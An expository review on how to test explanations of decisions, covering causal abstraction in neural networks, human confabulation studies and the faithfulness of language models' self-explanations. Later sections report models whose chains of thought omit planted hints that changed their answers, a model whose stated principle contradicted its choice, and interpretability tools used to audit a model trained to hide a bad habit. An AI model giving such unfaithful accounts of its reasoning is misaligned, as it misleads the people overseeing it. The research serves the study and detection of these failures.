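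In each of six further experiments, the bad explanation was hard to distinguish from the good one by observation alone. The causal abstraction error detected all six bad explanations, while interchange intervention accuracy detected two. Thirty interventions were usually enough, though the experiment with the gas needed more. The number needed depends mainly on how rarely the mistake shows. An explanation that is wrong about one input in a thousand takes on the order of a thousand tries to catch, however large the system is. The explanation that fails for B is wrong in 28 of 64 pairs, so six random swaps would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing it.

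The microprocessor is a useful case because its designers wrote down the algorithm it follows, whereas a network's designers never did. Success on systems like these is good evidence that the measure detects broken explanations when given the right map between levels. For a trained network, researchers have to search for that map.

### A map that does the work itself

B's slip shows how the search for a map can go wrong. Once B has written Q, the rest of his decision depends on two numbers, H and Q. Since Q is U + 2D, it determines both U and D. A Q of 0 means neither high card use nor a default, 1 means high card use, 2 means a default and 3 means both. So an auditor could propose a cleverer map that recovers U and D from Q and labels H and U together as "history and card use". To make a swap, she takes H and U from the source and D from the base, computes a new Q from U and D, and lets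 B finish.

With the clever map, B refuses if the source has both a short history and high card use, or if the base has a default. He matches the explanation in all 64 pairs, although he never considered history and card use together before bringing in the default. The map separated the entries again, which undid the step that made B different from A and left only a test of behaviour that B was certain to pass.

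Sutter and colleagues prove that something like this is possible for almost any network. If the maps can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- In each layer, some state of the activations would produce each possible output.
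- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

B's two numbers meet the condition about lost information because together they identify the whole file. The assumptions are also plausible for real networks. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, almost surely lose no information before training, if we ignore rounding.

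A proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone could find it, so the researchers tried to find one. In the equality experiment, they used a small neural network as the map instead of rotations. The fall in the third layer disappeared, which removed the evidence that the equalities belonged to the early layers. With a powerful enough map, even an untrained network with random settings matched the algorithm in more than 80 per cent of swaps. But the match for the algorithm that copies the first list stayed near 50 per cent with every map, which the researchers think was probably because their map was still too weak.

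A test on language models gave a starker result. The models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm finds the repeated name and gives the other one. Only the larger models learned the task. Yet before training, when every model's settings were random, the algorithm matched all of them in 100 per cent of swaps. It matched because the map had learned to do the task. The algorithm can't be an accurate account of how the untrained models did the task, since they couldn't do it.

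### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether simpler maps leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to search almost completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute this. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

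They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they started from the network and searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answer for every input when everything else is removed. They found 85, then worked out which logical operation each neuron in a circuit might be performing, which gave an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Second, they started from the algorithm, took two candidates, and looked for places in the network where swaps would match perfectly. Both candidates had such mappings, 159 in total.

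The result held across networks of different sizes. Fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping with a perfect score, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The numbers of mappings and readings grew quickly with network size. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, up to about four tasks, but didn't remove the problem.

Not all of these explanations contradict one another. Ben's file contains two sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, and a network can contain many circuits that are each enough for the right answer. This can be true of all 85 circuits, but running one by itself doesn't test the stronger claim that it produced the answer, because in the whole network everything runs together. Asiaee's results with GPT-2 Small, an older language model, show that such scores may differ little between a short explanation and a longer one. The task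 was again to supply the right name, and the test spoiled the sentence and then restored selected components. Restoring three components recovered 96 per cent of the model's normal preference for the right name, and restoring thirteen recovered 97 per cent.

The 159 mappings are more troubling because they passed the swap test. If one algorithm checks for "both" and another never does, they can't both be the steps a network took to reach its answer, at least if they are meant to describe the same neurons at the same level of detail.

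In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think researchers should stop expecting one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues consider a division good if it helps people understand causes, predict and intervene, and they think different purposes may call for different divisions.

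Pluralism is right about some of the variety. "A checks whether the applicant has both" and "A counts how many of the two she has" are both accurate, and the second is more detailed. But Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the kind of simplification in advance so that the explanations they found would be rivals. Pluralism also doesn't make A's explanation true of B. If an applicant asks whether the officer first combined her card use with her history or with her default, the answer is different for A and B, whatever anyone's purpose.

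### Restrictions and what they cost

Researchers have proposed several ways to exclude bad explanations. Each of them also excludes some good ones or leaves a gap.

| Restriction | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Give each variable in the explanation its own neurons | maps that mix everything together | misses values spread over shared neurons |
| Allow only linear maps, such as rotations | maps that decode the input and do the task | misses information stored in other ways |
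| Test the map on unfamiliar inputs | maps that have memorised their examples | a map can generalise and still be wrong |
| Disturb the omitted parts | influences that the explanation ignores | more runs, some in states that never normally occur |
| Prefer the smallest circuit | needless parts | the network may not work in the smallest way |

Giving each variable its own neurons is the strictest of these, and would stop the auditor from dividing B's Q between two variables. But Geiger and colleagues say that concepts in networks are usually spread over overlapping sets of neurons, and they extended the theory to allow for this.

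Allowing linear maps is a compromise. The map that unpacks Q isn't linear, because no weighted sum of H and Q equals U for every file. No rotation of the two numbers gives B a perfect score either. For a swap from Ana's file to turn a clean file into a refusal, it has to carry over B's whole total. But then a swap from a file with high card use and a default also produces a refusal, when the result should be a loan according to the explanation.

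In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with language models, linear maps also gave more sensible results than complicated ones. Their scores were close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to trust the linear results, but they can't formally justify doing so. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned a little of the task themselves. There is also strong evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. A researcher who allows only linear maps will wrongly reject an accurate explanation whenever the value it mentions is stored that way.

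Before researchers asked how complicated a map may be, they asked the same question about *probes*, small models trained to read a fact off a network's activations. A powerful probe can compute the fact itself, so its success doesn't show that the network used the fact. Researchers proposed several ways to penalise complicated probes but didn't agree on how large the penalty should be.

We can test an explanation on unfamiliar inputs without settling this question. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with another set. If the map had captured something the model uses, it would probably have stayed accurate. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, though, because their maps often generalised to new examples of the same kind, even in networks with random settings.

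Disturbing parts of a network can put it into a state that no input would produce and activate a normally dormant pathway. The explanation then describes something the network can do but doesn't. Méloux and colleagues discuss a dispute about this problem, in which defenders of distributed alignment search replied that their explanations still let people predict and control the network. That is a good defence of the explanations' usefulness, but a pathway that played no part in a particular decision doesn't explain what led to it, even if it helps people control later decisions.

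Preferring small circuits has the same weakness as preferring simple explanations when inferring goals from behavior. Méloux and colleagues question whether an entirely different explanation should be dismissed because it has one more neuron, and in their experiments size never singled out one explanation. In their 2026 work on abstraction error, they keep groups of variables separate, disturb the omitted parts and intervene on several variables at once. They say that this combination makes contrived maps harder to construct but doesn't exclude them.

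A perfect score therefore supports the claim that the process can be described by a map of this kind and responds to these swaps as the description predicts. Concluding that the decision actually came about this way also requires a reason for the map that doesn't depend on the score. For officer A the reason is obvious, because P is what he wrote on the slip. For a network, the best available reasons are that the map is simple, was fixed before the test, and works on inputs unlike those used to find it.

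Even the swaps are usually impossible with people. If A and B did their sums in their heads, the auditor would have nothing to exchange. Williams and colleagues point out that behaviour can still provide evidence about a mechanism, through unusual cases and the way performance breaks down. Suppose a phone call interrupts each officer after his first sum, so he decides on that subtotal alone and refuses if it is 2 or more. A would still refuse Ana, but he would lend to someone whose only fault was a default. B would lend to Ana and refuse the other applicant. These mistakes would show which sum each officer did first, even though their correct decisions never differ.

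## The decider's own account, and what it lets others predict

The auditor can ask an officer why he refused Ana, although she can't exchange the numbers in his head. Most explanations of human decisions rely on answers like his. He may lie by giving a pretext, or he may sincerely give a false account of his own reasons, which is called *confabulation*. Psychologists have been trying since the 1970s to find out how often people confabulate.

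### Choosing between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, possibly because shoppers like to look at everything before choosing. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

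In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". The researchers then asked them to name a detergent, expecting this pair to make them think of Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the average frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

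People also believed they had been influenced by things that had made no difference. In a third study, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib, and they found the passage just as moving. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the passage's effect on them. The researchers then showed the description to the students who had not read it, and their predictions of how it would have affected them were much the same.

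Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general ideas about what usually causes what, and that an outsider with the same ideas would give the same answers. These answers are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. An officer who no longer remembers Ana could look at her file, recall the lender's rule, and decide that he must have refused her for her history and card use. Any colleague could say the same. If he refuses more people just before lunch, neither he nor a colleague is likely to mention it.

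The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at predicting what would matter. A factor like position may have been only one of several causes, so people who named another cause may have been right that it mattered more. Others may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson also don't rule out that people could report accurately in some conditions, for example if someone trained them and interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

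A more serious objection is that the studies measured effects on groups, while the reports came from individuals. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, attribute this objection to Smith and Miller (1978). If memorising a word pair raises the share of students who say "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of the students who give that answer would have given it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" could be the correct explanation for them, and the experiment can't show which students they are.

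*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. It also objects to treating similar answers from participants and outsiders as evidence that participants lack access to their own cognitive processes. The objection is reasonable, because a participant and an outsider would also agree if both were right.

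### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) caught individual people giving reasons for a choice they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these, he used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

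Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps analysed, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including every swap they reported in interviews afterwards raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent thought they would notice such a swap if someone tried it on them.

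Three raters, who didn't know which trials involved a swap, compared the reasons people gave after swaps with those they gave on ordinary trials. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some reasons given after a swap were clearly confabulations, because they mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her for her smile. Many were too general to match to one face rather than the other.

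The experiment shows that confidence and detail are poor evidence that an account is true. Its implications for ordinary accounts are less clear. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, on which confabulation is normal and truthful reporting has to be argued for. But on an ordinary trial, the participant is holding the face she chose. Even if she finds her reasons by looking at the picture again, what appeals to her now may well be what appealed to her a few seconds ago.

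Later experiments suggest that people know more about their choices than they say at first. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised version in Singapore, in which 32 participants pointed out 17 per cent of the swaps straight away. When the researchers asked afterwards about problems with the task, the share of participants who had reported at least one swap rose to 75 per cent. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that people detect some swaps without reporting them.

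In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces but had an expert interviewer help people describe some of their choices. People who had this help detected the swap in 80 per cent of cases. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that we are usually unaware of how we decide, as Nisbett and Wilson said, but can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

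The effect is strikingly large, which counts against the view that the information was never there. But to detect a swap, a participant only needs to remember something about the face she chose. She could remember choosing the blonde woman and still be wrong about why. If the blonde woman's picture was always on the right, position might have influenced her choice, just as it did with the stockings.

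Other research also suggests that people's accounts combine memory with guesswork. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2021 study in which Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain–computer interface to measure the evidence behind people's decisions. Participants' reports reflected both this evidence and the feedback they received, and false feedback misled them more when the evidence was weak.

Psychologists have responded by being more selective about which reports they use. Ericsson and Simon distinguished reporting what one was attending to during a task from explaining why one did something, which takes further inference. In a 2011 analysis of 94 studies, Fox and colleagues found that thinking aloud had no detectable effect on people's accuracy on a task, but having to describe or explain their thinking changed their performance. So to learn what an officer considers, the auditor could have him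 think aloud while he reads the next file, rather than ask him about Ana a month later.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, presents five studies in which participants chose between options that differed in several ways, such as rental homes, and then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers inferred each person's method from their choices and compared it with the report. This avoids Smith and Miller's objection because it tests each individual separately. But because it relies on choices, it can't distinguish Abbott, who refused Ana because of her surname, from Baker, who applied the lender's rule first.

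### Access and truth

Whether the decider's account is true is a separate question from whether he formed it by access to the process that produced the decision, though the two are easily confused. The officers who dislike Ana's family show that the answers can differ.

| How the officer arrives at his account | True account | False account |
|---|---|---|
| works it out from the file and the rule | Baker says that he refused Ana for her history and card use | Abbott says the same |
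| remembers what he was thinking | Drew says that he needed both the credit grounds and the surname | Cole remembers the credit entries but not the surname, and says that they were his only reason |

Baker and Abbott reason the same way from the same evidence, but only Baker is right, because he applied the rule and Abbott never read the entries. Cole's memory is correct but incomplete, because he had also treated the surname as a sufficient reason.

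Accuracy depends only on whether the account is true, so Baker's explanation is accurate even though he worked it out as an outsider would. But how he formed it affects how far the auditor should trust it. An account that an officer infers from the rule will usually be right if he followed the rule, but it will be wrong for an officer like Abbott, whom the auditor most needs to catch. An officer who remembers the decision can at least tell her something she couldn't have worked out from the file.

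### Predicting altered cases

Without a record of what the decider actually did, a listener can still find out whether his account helps her predict what else he will do. *Simulatability* is how well a listener who has the explanation can predict the decider's other decisions. To measure what the explanation contributes, researchers have a listener predict decisions on altered cases, first without the explanation and then with it. The *simulatability gain* is the difference in accuracy:

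gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A listener who is already right 90 per cent of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A normalised gain of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative number means it makes the predictions worse.

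A hypothetical listener has seen Ana's file and knows that the lender refused her a loan, but doesn't know the lender's rule. The researcher asks the listener to predict the lender's decision on three copies of the file, each with one entry changed. The lender would approve the copy with a longer history and the copy with lower card use, but refuse the copy with a default added. Without an explanation, the listener guesses that the decision stays the same each time, so she is right about one copy in three. The table shows how she might do after hearing various explanations.

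| Explanation | Correct predictions | Normalised gain | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Short history and high card use together; either alone would have been fine." | 3 of 3 | 1 | yes |
| "Her refusal depended on her high card use." | 2 of 3 | 1/2 | yes |
| "Her income is too low." | 1 of 3 | 0 | no |
| "Her file met one of our conditions for refusal." | 1 of 3 | 0 | yes |
| "We lend only to people who have recovered from a default." | 0 of 3 | −1/2 | no |

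The last explanation leads her to expect a loan if Ana has a default and a refusal otherwise, which is wrong for all three copies. The score separates informative explanations from useless ones reasonably well, but the true statement about the lender's conditions scores the same as the false one about income.

### Explanations that give away the answer

In a simpler version of the test, the listener predicts the decision being explained. She reads Ana's file and the explanation, then says whether the lender refused the loan. If the explanation includes "so we could not offer her a loan", she will answer correctly without learning why the lender refused. A decider could then get an excellent score by restating every decision and adding a few words about sound lending.

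In 2020 Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a correction, which they called *leakage-adjusted simulatability*. They first test whether a listener can predict the decision from the explanation alone, without seeing the case. If she can, the explanation leaks the answer. They then calculate the gain separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, and give the two results equal weight:

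adjusted gain = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for the others)

Suppose that listeners are right 60 per cent of the time without explanations, 100 per cent with explanations that leak the answer, and 65 per cent with the others. If 80 per cent of the explanations leak, the ordinary gain is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 points. If only 20 per cent leak, it is 12 points. The adjusted gain gives the two groups equal weight, so it is 22.5 points in both cases, and a decider can't raise it just by leaking the answer more often. Leaking still affects the adjusted gain, since explanations that leak get half of the weight.

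Asking the listener to predict decisions in altered cases avoids most of the problem. In the tests that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes, the listener sees the original decision whether or not she gets the explanation, so an explanation that merely repeats the decision adds nothing. To help her, it has to tell her something that also applies to the altered case.

### When language models explain themselves

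Researchers have adapted these tests to check language models' explanations of their own answers. A model may give its reasons after answering, or it may first write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2023, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) describe in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. Turpin's team added something to the prompt that would bias the answer, such as a user's suggestion that the answer was A, or a series of worked examples in which the answer was always A. If the bias changed the model's answer and the reasoning didn't mention it, they counted the reasoning as unfaithful. The models often failed this test. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model may not recognise the pattern that biases it, in which case we could hardly expect the model to mention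 it.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They gave the models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model had changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Most of the chains of thought therefore left out a cause of the answer, even though they looked like complete derivations.

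Hints like these work less often on newer models, which makes the test less informative about them, but the hints still work on small models. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added to each question a sentence in which a supposed expert endorsed a wrong answer. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing the wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in no more than 1.8 per cent of their explanations, and the other did so in 6.4 per cent.

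When a model's explanation doesn't mention the expert, the computation that writes it may not use the expert's opinion, or may use it without mentioning it. To find out which, Eftekharizadeh intervened on the models' internal states as they explained themselves. In one model, a direction in the activations very accurately indicated which answer the expert had endorsed, and changing the state along that direction affected the explanation stage. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert, produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect, so the effect alone doesn't show that the explanation stage used the expert's opinion.

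A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the interventions compared differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that access is "not established". The explanations still left out a major cause of the answers, whether or not the models had access to it.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could avoid omitting any influential word by repeating the whole question as its explanation, so counting omissions isn't enough. They therefore insert random words into a question and measure whether the explanation mentions a word more often when it has a larger effect on the answer. In one example, the question was whether a description of people in a carriage pulled by four horses contradicted the claim that the horses were scrawny. Adding "joyous" to the description of the horses changed the answer considerably,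 and the explanation said that joyous horses aren't scrawny.

The explanations by Llama 2 70B, the largest model tested, left out 24 per cent of the words that changed its answers to common-sense questions, and 29 per cent for questions like the one about the horses. By that measure, its explanations of the common-sense answers were better, but they mentioned most of the influential words because they repeated much of the question. The correlation between a word's effect and whether it was mentioned was only 0.08 for those explanations, compared with 0.41 for the others.

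Parcalabescu and Frank object that all tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation matches the process inside the model. A model might produce its answers and explanations by separate processes and still be consistent. They are right that consistency isn't enough, but separate processes wouldn't make an explanation false. Baker worked out his account from the file, and that doesn't make it false either. Separate processes would mean that the model lacked access to how it reached its answers, and that somebody would have to establish the truth of its explanations in another way.

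### Do self-explanations help others predict?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports the largest test of whether models' explanations improve predictions. The researchers turned records from seven datasets into questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or whom a self-driving car should spare. Eighteen models answered the questions and explained their answers. Five models, including some of the eighteen, then predicted how the eighteen would answer questions about similar records, which differed from the originals in at most two features. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions.

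Every model's explanations made the predictions more accurate, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. This is a normalised gain of 11 to 36.5 per cent, so the best explanations eliminated about a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions can't be perfectly predictable. For one model with a normalised gain of 35.6 per cent, the researchers estimated that the highest possible gain was 77.8 per cent.

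The gains ranged from 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas to 43 per cent for diabetes. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were *highly misleading*, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that in such cases it would not intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it had the car swerve. The victims' sex evidently affected its decision, though the principle it stated implied otherwise.

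The researchers also tested whether the models drew on knowledge of themselves. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average normalised gain for the three best models in each family.

| Models being explained | Their own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
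| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than outsiders' in every family, and the researchers infer that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The advantage can't come entirely from models rereading their own chains of thought, because the Gemma models have it too and don't write one. But the advantage is small, since an outsider's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. These explanations seem to convey mostly a sensible theory of why anyone would give that answer.

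### Turning an internal state into text

Instead of relying on what a model says about itself, one can try to translate its internal state. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which turn a model's activations into English and back again. As Šekrst and Geld explain, the method uses two modified copies of the model:

1. The researcher records the activations *h* at one layer of the original model, about two-thirds of the way through.
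2. The first copy, called the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own version of the activations, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make ĥ as close as possible to *h*.

The standard score is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction recovers:

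1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. For three Claude models the score is between about 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in it requires the description to be readable, so the researchers first train the verbaliser on ordinary summaries of the preceding text and then penalise it for departing too far from that style.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good score shows that the text *identifies* the state, not that it *describes* the state accurately. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score.

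For example, the officer who adds up history and card use on a slip of paper writes a 2 for Ana. Suppose someone describes the slip as "a 2, which he wrote to record how many children she has". A reader could reproduce the slip perfectly from this description, even though it is wrong about what the number is for. Only a test of what the slip does, such as swapping it for another, can provide evidence about the number's purpose.

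Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which suggests that the score rewards truth to some extent. But deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims, so a false claim may be useful merely because it is close to the truth. The pattern was also noisy, and the test covered only claims about the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it. The rate of invented details did not fall as training went on.

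The best evidence for the descriptions comes from interventions. When a Claude model was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description of its state mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse". In another experiment, a description said that even numbers earned a reward. When the researchers changed this to a penalty and intervened in the same way, the model's answers changed.

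Other methods have also confirmed some descriptions. One set suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had mistaken an English-speaking user for a Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another test, an automated auditor used these descriptions to examine a model that other researchers had trained to hide a bad habit, and it found the cause without seeing the training data.

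Šekrst and Geld accept these results but draw a weaker conclusion from them. The intervention with even numbers shows that the state affects the answer, but not that the state is a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers would respond in the same way. They make the same point about descriptions of a model as suspecting it is being tested. Making the test more realistic changes how often such descriptions appear, but it would also change a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts.

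The rhyming case supports the method more than this suggests. "It plans to end on 'rabbit'" implies that changing the state should change the last word, and the experiment could have shown that it didn't. The description passed a test that the reconstruction score doesn't provide. It is debatable how much more "plan" means than a state that exists in advance and influences the last word, but explaining why the line ended as it did may not require more. The result supports the description the researchers tested and gives some reason to take similar ones seriously.

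Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and looking for recurring themes rather than trusting single claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where the method would be most useful, such as when a model has a hidden goal and nobody has an independent record of it. They want researchers to test a sample of descriptions by intervention and to report what identifies a state separately from what the state supposedly does. They also want researchers to publish the error rate for claims that people can check, as a minimum estimate of the rate for claims that people can't check.

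### Prediction as a test of accuracy

A false account can predict decisions very well as long as new cases resemble past ones. Suppose that for months every applicant with a short credit history happens to be under 25, and everyone else is older. An officer follows the lender's rule but sincerely says that he refuses young people with high card use, and anyone with a default. A listener who believes him will predict every decision correctly. Then a 40-year-old woman who has just moved to the country applies, with a short history and high card use. The listener expects her to get the loan, but the officer refuses her.

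If two factors always occur together in the data, a test that uses only real records can't detect an account that confuses them, because the confusion never leads to a wrong prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses only real records, with good reason, since an earlier method of altering cases produced medically inconsistent patients. But separating the factors requires a constructed case, to which the decider may respond oddly.

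The score also depends on the listener. Someone who already knows the lender's rule gains nothing from hearing why the lender refused Ana, though the explanation is just as true. A more capable listener may learn more from the same explanation. In the experiments with language models, the smaller predictors were more likely to change their answers when they saw an altered case, regardless of what the explanation implied.

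A true account may even make predictions worse. Abbott refused Ana because of her surname. If he admits this, a listener will expect him to grant the loan to someone with the same file and a different surname. But Abbott applies the lender's rule to everybody outside the family, so he would refuse that applicant too, because of their history and card use. The listener would have done better to assume that a different surname wouldn't change the outcome. To predict correctly, she also needs to know how Abbott treats other people, which is not part of his reason for refusing Ana.
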